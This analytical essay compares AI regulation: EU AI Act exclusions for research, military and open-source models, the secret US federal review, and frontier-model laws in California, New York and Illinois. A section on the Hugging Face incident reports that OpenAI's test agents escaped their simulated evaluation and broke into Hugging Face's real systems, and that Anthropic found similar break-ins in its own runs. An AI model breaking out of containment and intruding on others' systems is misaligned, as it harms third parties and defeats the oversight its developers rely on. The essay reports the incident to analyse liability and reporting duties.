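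Companies can do real science. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators think work by a unit such as Google Health could qualify for the research exclusion in certain circumstances. The legal test depends on purpose, so a regulator needs a way to recognise science that does not rely on the type of organisation doing it.

EU data protection law now offers one. According to Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has published six factors that indicate scientific research:

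- a methodical approach, with a research plan
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- verifiable results that are open to scrutiny, normally through peer review
- researchers who are free to make scientific choices independently
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new to science

Research that meets all six is presumed scientific. If it misses one, the organisation must explain why it still qualifies.

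The imaginary developer's secret work on a successor would do badly on scrutiny, and perhaps on contributing to general knowledge. The factors are useful because an inspector can compare them with published papers and research plans. Unlike Pistillo's test, they do not disqualify research for having a commercial aim. However, they govern the use of personal data, and courts do not have to apply them to the AI Act. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission for guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), particularly for areas such as pre-clinical research and product development.

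### The complaint from universities

Many academics worry that the exclusions are too narrow for ordinary research. Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that the exclusions protect building and using a system but do not clearly protect publishing it.

Machine-learning researchers routinely publish their code and models with their papers, and major conferences encourage this so that others can check the results. Article 2(6) refers only to putting a system into service, and Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply only until a system or model is placed on the market. Uploading a model to a public website could end the protection these provisions give, even if the researchers charge nothing. An online demonstration could also cause a problem, since a model with a user interface may count as an AI system.

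The consequences could be serious for a small group. A high-risk system must have documentation, data governance, protection against cyberattacks, and risk management throughout its life. A doctoral student who builds an experimental tool for screening job applicants is unlikely to have the money or legal advice to meet these requirements, or to maintain the tool after graduating. Research on prohibited uses, such as certain forms of social scoring, has even less protection. Wernick and Meding think that in-house work on such a system could create liability.

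They consider the reply that, because freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, the Act's silence on academic publishing could be read as permission. They answer that the Act already protects science through specific exceptions, and publishing is not among them. Another reply is that the Act is product-safety law and papers are not products. They answer that the Act also protects people's fundamental rights, which research systems can affect.

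The argument that a free academic upload is not a commercial activity seems stronger than Wernick and Meding allow. They argue that the Act uses "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work, partly because it exempts personal, non-professional use. But that exemption applies to people who use AI systems, so it is little guide to when a supplier is acting commercially. Under the Blue Guide's criteria, a single upload to accompany a paper would often count as non-commercial.

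In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) also argue that the Act relies on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research, even though universities and companies often build models together. They ask whether someone must check a research model's compliance all the way back to its origin if it later becomes a product. They fear a repeat of EU data protection law, whose research exemptions were meant to give scientists flexibility but often produced more paperwork. Their position paper is based on a reading of the Act's text and offers no case in which the Act stopped a project.

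For general-purpose models, the danger to universities is probably smaller than these papers suggest. Wernick and Meding wrote while the Code of Practice was still a draft, and the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's later guidelines puts most academic models outside the category. The danger remains for small high-risk systems, such as the student's recruitment tool.

The exclusions can be too narrow and too broad at once because they depend on release. Universities release their work, so a student who publishes a modest tool may lose the protection. A company can keep its work secret and may stay protected even if its model is far more dangerous. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers share only models, state that the models are for science, and restrict downloads to research use. They concede that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models and fails where the risk is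 obvious.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins.

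Article 2(6) would be of little help to OpenAI, because a company that measures the abilities of models it sells or plans to sell is not using them solely for science.

Article 2(8) is a better defence. An evaluation is a testing activity, so it falls outside the Act if the models were unreleased and OpenAI had not put them into service internally. If staff were already using the same models for everyday work, the exclusion would no longer apply under Pistillo's reading. If the models were already on sale, neither of the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) would apply.

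The exception for real-world testing is harder to apply. OpenAI designed a simulated test and did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face. The definition refers to testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so the literal wording favours the company. But the agents acted on real systems. If an accidental escape never counts as real-world testing, a developer whose containment fails is in a better legal position than one that openly plans a real-world test and accepts the conditions.

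Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that a Commission official said the Act could apply if a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market. This reading makes practical sense, because an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not its model is on sale, but Article 2(8) does not mention effects on the market. The Commission would need to rely on the real-world exception or show that the models were already in service.

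Reporting duties are also disputed. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training company's website, questions whether the Act required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act on reporting. As Kwon and Casper read it, signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's lifecycle, even if they never release the model.

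OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission while this argument was still unresolved. Commission officials said in July that both companies had done so before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Formal requests followed.

Those requests may not depend on whether the Act covered the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and have safety duties for them. The Commission can ask how well a company secures those models, and the answer may reveal much about how the company contains its tests. The Commission would find it harder to demand the unreleased model itself. A developer with nothing on the EU market could refuse both demands on the same ground.

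### Military and national security work

Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched, whoever carries out the work for them. It also excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

The exclusion applies only "in so far" as the use is military, so the Act can cover some uses of a system and not others. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage is excluded while an army uses it only for defence. If the police borrow it to watch a demonstration, the Act covers that use, even if it is temporary (Recital 24). A company that offers the program to both armies and police forces cannot call it exclusively military.

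General-purpose models are the most important dual-use case, because the same model can summarise intelligence reports or school essays. Article 2(3) excludes military "AI systems" but does not mention models, whereas the two research exclusions in Article 2 mention both. If a developer sold its model to the public and a defence ministry built a targeting system on it, the ministry's system would be excluded, but the developer would still have the ordinary duties for the model. The outcome is less clear if the developer built a model for the ministry alone. The developer could argue that it never placed the model on the open market, and the ministry could invoke its state's authority over national security.

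The legislators gave two reasons for excluding military and national security work from the Act. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Act treats international law as the better framework for the use of lethal force. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) examine these reasons and doubt that the treaties required such a broad exclusion. In a 2020 case about telecommunications companies that stored customers' data, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The judgment suggests that the legislators could have brought more of this work under the Act, but it does not help an inspector much now, because the Act expressly excludes the work.

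Other bodies may check what the Commission cannot, but their powers vary. The Dutch intelligence service works under a 2017 statute that requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, which Constantino and van der Linden compare to the AI Act's own requirements. They worry more about states whose intelligence services already have a questionable record. Countries also define national security differently, and some include police intelligence units. A draft treaty from the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, would have exempted only systems that protect "essential" national security interests, though the meaning of "essential" would also have caused disputes.

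For weapons, the main rules are the Hague and Geneva Conventions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the state that wants the weapon carries out the review. Constantino and van der Linden add that international courts usually act years after a violation, if they act at all. These arrangements include no equivalent of an AI Office that can ask for a model's test results before anyone uses it.

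The Act's inspectors should regain oversight when a military AI system moves to civilian use. A targeting or surveillance tool that passes to the police would probably be a high-risk system, which needs technical documentation and a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. Its developer had no duty under the Act to prepare that documentation while the work was military. The regulator would also have to find out that the police had the tool, and military secrecy could make that difficult.

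## Open-source models in EU law and in the US federal review

The EU AI Act lets the developers of some open-source models skip documentation that the AI Office could otherwise request. The US government's review of advanced models reportedly excludes open models entirely.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, whatever the licence says. An open-source model also has a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. The difference matters in EU law, but press reports on the American review use the two terms almost interchangeably.

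### What the EU exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for a qualifying open-source model. Article 54(6) also exempts a non-EU provider of such a model from appointing an authorised representative to deal with the authorities on its behalf.

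The AI Office can still investigate providers of open models. Article 53(3) requires all providers to cooperate with it, and its power to request "any additional information" has no exception for such models. An official could therefore ask how a developer tested whether its model could help people make weapons. But the developer may have no records of this, and one based in Beijing may have nobody in Europe to receive the request.

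The European Commission's guidelines give two reasons for the exemption: open-source models can contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing a model's weights and architecture already makes it fairly transparent. But according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the duties concerning training data and copyright remain. An open licence would therefore have been no defence against the August requests about missing training summaries that Mondaq described.

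Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act separately excludes open-source AI systems from the Act's scope. The exclusion does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited uses, or systems covered by Article 50, which requires developers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content. An open-source spam filter would probably be excluded, while an open-source chatbot or recruitment tool would not. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the open-source exemptions are not "blank cheques".

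Article 2(12) does not mention models. A developer that releases both a model and a chatbot built on it must therefore check separately whether each is exempt.

### The Commission's tests for open source

To qualify for the Article 53(2) exemption, a developer must meet three conditions, which concern its licence, what it charges and what it publishes. The European Commission's guidelines explain each one.

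The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires some commercial users to get a separate licence, or requires further permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may require credit to the original developer and may require anyone who distributes modified versions to use the same terms.

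Developers may verify users' identities before a download, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. They may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. Under this rule, developers could presumably forbid users from designing pathogens, but they could not forbid competitors from using the model.

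Wernick and Meding advised academics to limit downloads to research use, to strengthen their claim to the research exclusions. If those exclusions turned out not to apply, that restriction would make the academics ineligible for the open-source exemption. A group whose upload is not a commercial activity avoids this problem, because the duties for models do not apply to it.

The test on charges covers more than a price for the download. The Commission also counts it as monetisation if a developer

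- lets academics use the model for free but charges companies
- makes users buy support or maintenance to get access
- offers the model only on its own website, and charges for access or shows advertisements there
- collects personal data from users, unless it does so strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially

A developer may still sell optional services, including a premium version with more features, if the open model works without them. This matters because many companies give away a model's weights and sell access to it on their own servers.

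To pass the third test, the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The Commission does not require the training data, the training code or the results of safety tests. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act even if nobody outside the company could rebuild it or check how the company tested it.

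### Three open-weight models

Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a web article from May, lists the licences and sizes of several open-weight models. All of them use only some of their parameters for each token. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only these active parameters, so

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The table applies this formula to three of the models. The list does not give the number of training tokens, so the fourth column assumes 40 trillion, the same as for the imaginary developer. The last column gives the number of tokens at which each model would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

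| Model | Licence | Active parameters | Compute at 40 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | 49 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 34 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | 41 billion | 9.8 × 10^24 | 41 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's own | 17 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 98 trillion |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences grant all four rights, so DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 should pass the licence test. Their developers would qualify for the exemption if they also published the required usage information and charged only for optional services, and if the models stayed below the systemic-risk threshold.

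Llama 4 Maverick probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. Meta would therefore have to provide the full documentation for this model, although the model is the smallest of the three by active parameters. Meta released it in April 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

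DeepSeek could be in the opposite position. Its model appears to have a fully open licence, but if training used more than 34 trillion tokens, the licence no longer exempts DeepSeek from any duty. Mistral Large 3 is close enough to the threshold that a slightly longer training run would change its legal position. These estimates are rough and leave out later training stages, which count towards the Act's cumulative total.

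Newer open models reach the threshold with fewer training tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro with 104 billion active parameters, so about 16 trillion tokens would be enough. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has passed the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that several developers disclosed too little for a direct estimate of training compute. It therefore looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as some models known to have passed 10^25 operations, then estimated their compute by other means.

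### How the exemption ends

The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must meet every duty, whatever the licence. Under Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt it. The provider must keep the full documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative, in addition to meeting the safety duties for such models. An open licence would not exempt the imaginary developer from any of these duties, because its model is far above the threshold.

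A model can cross the threshold months before its developer publishes a licence. A company that plans to give its model away must still notify the Commission of it. The company must also protect the weights from theft, apparently until it posts them online. Protecting them until then gives the developer time to find a dangerous ability while it can still decide against release.

Passing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Until the Commission accepts the argument, all the duties apply. An open model that only just passes 10^25 operations may have a good case, since the most advanced models now use far more. If the argument succeeds, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk and the open-source exemption applies again.

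The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets it act when a small model proves unusually capable, but for an open model the decision may come late. The developer may lawfully have kept no technical documentation, and thousands of people may already have copies of the weights.

Most people who alter those copies have no duties under the rules for models. According to the European Commission's FAQ, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary developer's model, that threshold is 8 × 10^25 operations. A person could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute. The rule protects small businesses that adapt open models, but it also means that the Act requires no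 risk assessment beyond the original developer's for most altered versions.

### The American review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review with AI developers. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which officials and the developer choose together. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, presumably by letting its operators find and fix weaknesses before a model that could exploit them is widely available.

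Coverage depends on how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends government networks, sets the threshold using a classified benchmark. The order does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval for developing or publishing a model. It does not mention open models, which officials exempted in the framework they wrote afterwards.

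Officials presented that framework to technology companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration did not intend to publish it, so the public's information about it comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and risks to national security, and that it excludes open models. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by American companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exclusion in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote that officials were considering adding open-weight models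 later. The four reports agree on the exclusion, though the journalists may have spoken to some of the same people.

According to Axios, the framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. But the review takes place before release, when every model is still closed and its developer can only promise to open it. None of these reports explains whether a promise is enough, or whether a model with a licence like Meta's counts as open. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

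An exemption matters even though the review is voluntary, because Ramkumar reports that executives thought it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Axios reports that during the 30 days, employees' access to the model would be limited and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. These restrictions would hinder a company that uses its newest model to build the next one. The American review therefore limits internal use, which EU law handles badly, but it does so only for closed models.

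The exemption might also hurt the companies it covers. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has examined. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when officials explained the rules, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard for them to plan. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Mitchell reports that officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving.

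CBS News confirmed in September that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the administration had added open models. The proposed FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led federal system. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements.

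Some developers of open models have meanwhile accepted a different kind of check. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page agreement with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One signatory was Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December. This voluntary commitment applies to the company, so Nvidia may have an auditor even though its open models are outside the federal review. The auditor would work for Nvidia.

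### Can open weights replace inspection?

The best argument for exempting open models is that anyone can inspect them. A researcher who has the weights can run a model without its developer's permission, look at its inner layers, remove its safeguards and publish the results. The developer cannot log the researcher's queries. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach did not have this freedom at OpenAI. The Commission would need a formal decision to get the same access to a closed model.

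This advantage probably makes some inspection of open models unnecessary. An official who wants to know what a published model can do does not need to demand the weights, because the NSA can download the model and run its own classified benchmark on it the same day.

But the weights show only the result of training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that they encode much of what the model learned. Researchers can sometimes extract fragments of the training data from the weights, but not a full list of what the developer used. Nor can researchers see which safety tests the developer ran, which results it ignored, or whether an earlier version attacked somebody's servers during an evaluation. The weights also don't record how well the developer protected the model before release or what its staff used the model for.

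The weights alone do not even show whether the EU exemption applies. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded file, but estimating training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which is in the developer's logs. For a model near the threshold, such as Mistral Large 3, an official would have to ask the developer for that number.

Publishing a model also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will examine it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, and running a model of that size requires expensive hardware. A university group might be able to run it, but nobody is required to try, and a researcher who finds a problem cannot make the developer explain it. Outsiders cannot repeat the government's test of hacking ability, because the benchmark is secret.

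The most serious problem is that outsiders can start examining the weights only after publication. If a closed model is found to help people build weapons, the developer can switch it off or restrict it. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. A developer of an open model can delete its own copy of the weights and stop new downloads, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. The American review aims to give defenders a head start of a few weeks, but an open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day.

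*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, argues for the exemption on the ground that release is permanent. Once a developer publishes a model, people produce thousands of altered versions. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, yet still lead users to think the government had approved their version. Oktenli would rather test the systems people actually run, including their tools, permissions and network access.

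He is right that a test of the original model cannot certify every descendant. But the objection is weaker if testers look for dangerous abilities instead of good behaviour. They can remove the safeguards themselves, or train the model further on a dangerous task, and measure how well it performs. The test then covers what the model can do if someone later strips out the safeguards. Better tools and further training could still add abilities the testers did not foresee, so a test before release gives a minimum estimate of the danger. That estimate can still help a developer decide whether to publish.

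#### Research, China and dependence on vendors

Oktenli also makes a case for open models. Independent researchers can reproduce each other's findings on them and develop defences. Hospitals and power companies can run a model on their own machines instead of sending sensitive data to a supplier. Government agencies can adapt one without depending on a single company's policies or finances. He argues that a compulsory review would favour the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers. It would also face free-speech objections, which American law allows against limits on publishing code.

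Most of these benefits would remain after a short review. A hospital can still run a model locally after the government has tested it for a month, and researchers can study it just as freely. The benefits disappear only if the review is so slow, costly or unpredictable that developers stop publishing weights. That could happen under a badly designed licensing system. It is less likely under a voluntary review of up to 30 days, although secret criteria would make that review hard to predict too.

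Competition with China is a harder problem for supporters of review. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If the United States delayed only American open models, some users would presumably switch to Chinese ones that no American official had reviewed before release. Epoch AI earlier found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the most capable models, so a month's delay is significant.

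But the same figure is also a reason the exemption could be dangerous. If a closed model is good enough at hacking to need federal review, an open model of similar ability may follow within a few months, and the framework would not cover it. Nolan notes that the exemption also seems to exclude from review the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The EU can send these companies a binding request if they supply their models on its market, though collecting a fine from a company with no European office could be difficult.

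### The two designs compared

In the EU, an open licence helps only developers whose models are below the level of systemic risk. The American review Works differently, because the US government has no interest in reviewing weak models, open or closed, so an open licence helps only developers whose models are capable enough to be covered. If the imaginary developer released its very large model under an open licence, it would keep all its duties in the EU, but in the United States it could avoid a review that an equally capable closed model would be expected to undergo.

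The EU's design fits the danger better because an open release, though it makes some checks easier, removes the developer's chance to correct a mistake. The most capable open models therefore need more examination before release than closed ones. Oktenli himself writes that "Capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption that applies at any level of capability.

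The European approach also has drawbacks. Above the threshold of 10^25 operations, the Act does not reduce open developers' duties to account for what they publish, even where officials could read it online. A small developer that crosses the threshold owes the same kinds of duties as OpenAI. Below the threshold, the exemption frees open developers from having to record how they tested their models, which the weights cannot show. A narrower exemption could excuse them from documenting what they have already made public but still require them to keep their test results.

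Much of the American exemption's effect depends on which unreleased models count as open. If a stated plan to publish is enough to qualify, a company could keep its best model in-house for months, skip the review and then decide not to publish. The framework may have a rule against this, but the public cannot check whether it does.

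## Universities and smaller developers under US state laws

The federal review is voluntary, so American developers of frontier models get most of their binding duties from three states. The first state law was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026.

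President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

### What developers must disclose

All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anyone who exceeds the computing threshold is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which exceed both. The revenue of affiliates (organisations under common control) counts too, so a company cannot stay below the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary.

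New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, secure unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

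Smaller frontier developers publish much less than large ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists what their reports must contain in Illinois: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. New York requires the same items, and an official could not tell from them whether the model is dangerous.

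| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

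The rows on audits and whistleblowers are based on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026). The attorney general enforces the penalties in each state, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But New York's penalty clause, as amended, covers only large frontier developers (New York State Senate, 2026), so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

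### Who can check the disclosures

Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials the power to enter a developer's premises, question its staff or test its models. Large developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, but they write the summaries themselves. An attorney general who sues a developer can demand evidence through the court, but needs some reason to suspect a violation before suing.

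New York nearly gave officials more access. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have let the attorney general obtain a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It would also have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The amended Act drops both rules. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish and must keep the full text for five years, but no clause entitles officials to see it.

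The rewrite also narrowed incident reporting. Under the 2025 version, a model acting on its own without a user's request was a reportable incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The San Francisco Public Press traces the change to 12 lines copied from California's law. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. It would probably have been reportable under New York's 2025 text, but probably would not be under the amended one.

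New York's new office, part of the state's financial regulator, can make rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring more information after an incident. The office has a budget of $10.4 million, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* (2026). Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and provide a contact for official inquiries. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue.

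#### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent private auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawmakers worried that too few firms could do this work, but Representative Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms already could, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

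Illinois will learn more from the audit than from a published framework, because an outsider will have compared the company's conduct with its promises. But the company writes those promises, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The state still gets no power to examine the model itself.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, of September 2026, focus on auditors rather than developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. Measures like these can make auditors more trustworthy, but a register of auditors does not by itself oblige any developer to hire one.

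### New York's exemption for universities

The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), the codified section 1426, excludes accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. The Act's framework, reporting and registration requirements therefore do not apply to that research. The Act does not define academic research, but selling access to a model would probably fall outside the exemption, even if a university's own professors had built the model.

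The amended RAISE Act limits its university exemption to institutions in New York state, while the 2025 version exempted accredited universities wherever they were. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model could now have duties under the Act if the model operated in New York, but a Manhattan university doing the same research would be exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's law has no exemption for universities.

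New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute, and the Act does not limit this exemption to academic research. The consortium runs a supercomputer at the State University of New York at Buffalo, which campuses across the state use for research and training, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Expanding Access to AI for the Public Good*. The 2025 text did not mention the consortium. Adding it protects a public project that the state supports, but also means the Act would impose no safety duties on the consortium if it trained a frontier model.

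In November 2026 New York launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will use the same computing power for the state's own testing (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). The centre will test frontier systems independently (Daws, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). The RAISE Act gives it no right to demand a model, so it will have to test what is publicly available or what developers agree to share.

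### Three worked examples

#### A university above the threshold

Suppose a university in New York trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

6 × 10^12 parameters × (2 × 10^13) tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs $167 million.

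If the university studies the model and publishes papers about it, New York's Act does not apply. In California, the university would be a frontier developer. A big research university can take in $6 billion a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If all of that counts as gross revenue, the university is a large frontier developer and must produce the same framework and reports as OpenAI. In Illinois, it would also need a yearly audit, unless another provision of that law exempted it.

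New York's Act might not cover a state university, even when the university is not doing research. The Act applies to a "person", and its definition of that term lists individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

#### The same model in a spin-out company

The university now transfers the model to a new company with no revenue, founded by its professors. The company trains the model a little further, using 2 × 10^24 operations, and starts selling access to it.

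Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on every duty. A spin-out that received a model this way could not have inherited the university's exemption. But the rule would not have applied if the university had kept even one patent, because it would not have transferred all its rights.

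The amended Act has no such rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and the test is how much computing power "the person has used". The spin-out has used one-fiftieth of the threshold. New York's office could argue that a model's total includes the original training run, so anyone who trains it further has trained a frontier model. But that clause covers how to count a model's computing power, and the definition of a developer depends on what the person did. On the more natural reading, the spin-out has no obligations under the Act, even if it later earns $600 million a year from the model. It would become a frontier developer only when it trained a new model above the threshold.

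When a university gives a model to a business, the university may be the one with duties under the Act. Giving a model to a third party for use or modification counts as deploying it, and giving it to a business is hard to describe as academic research. The university might then have to publish a risk summary for a model it no longer controls. The drafters considered changes of ownership, because a large developer must renew its registration when a model changes hands, but they did not carry over the rule that made the new owner responsible.

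#### A rich laboratory with no revenue

The imaginary developer introduced at the start trained its model with 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $333 million at the same prices. If it has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing, it is far below the $500 million revenue threshold, because investment is not revenue. Even if interest on the money counted, 4% of $3 billion would be only $120 million.

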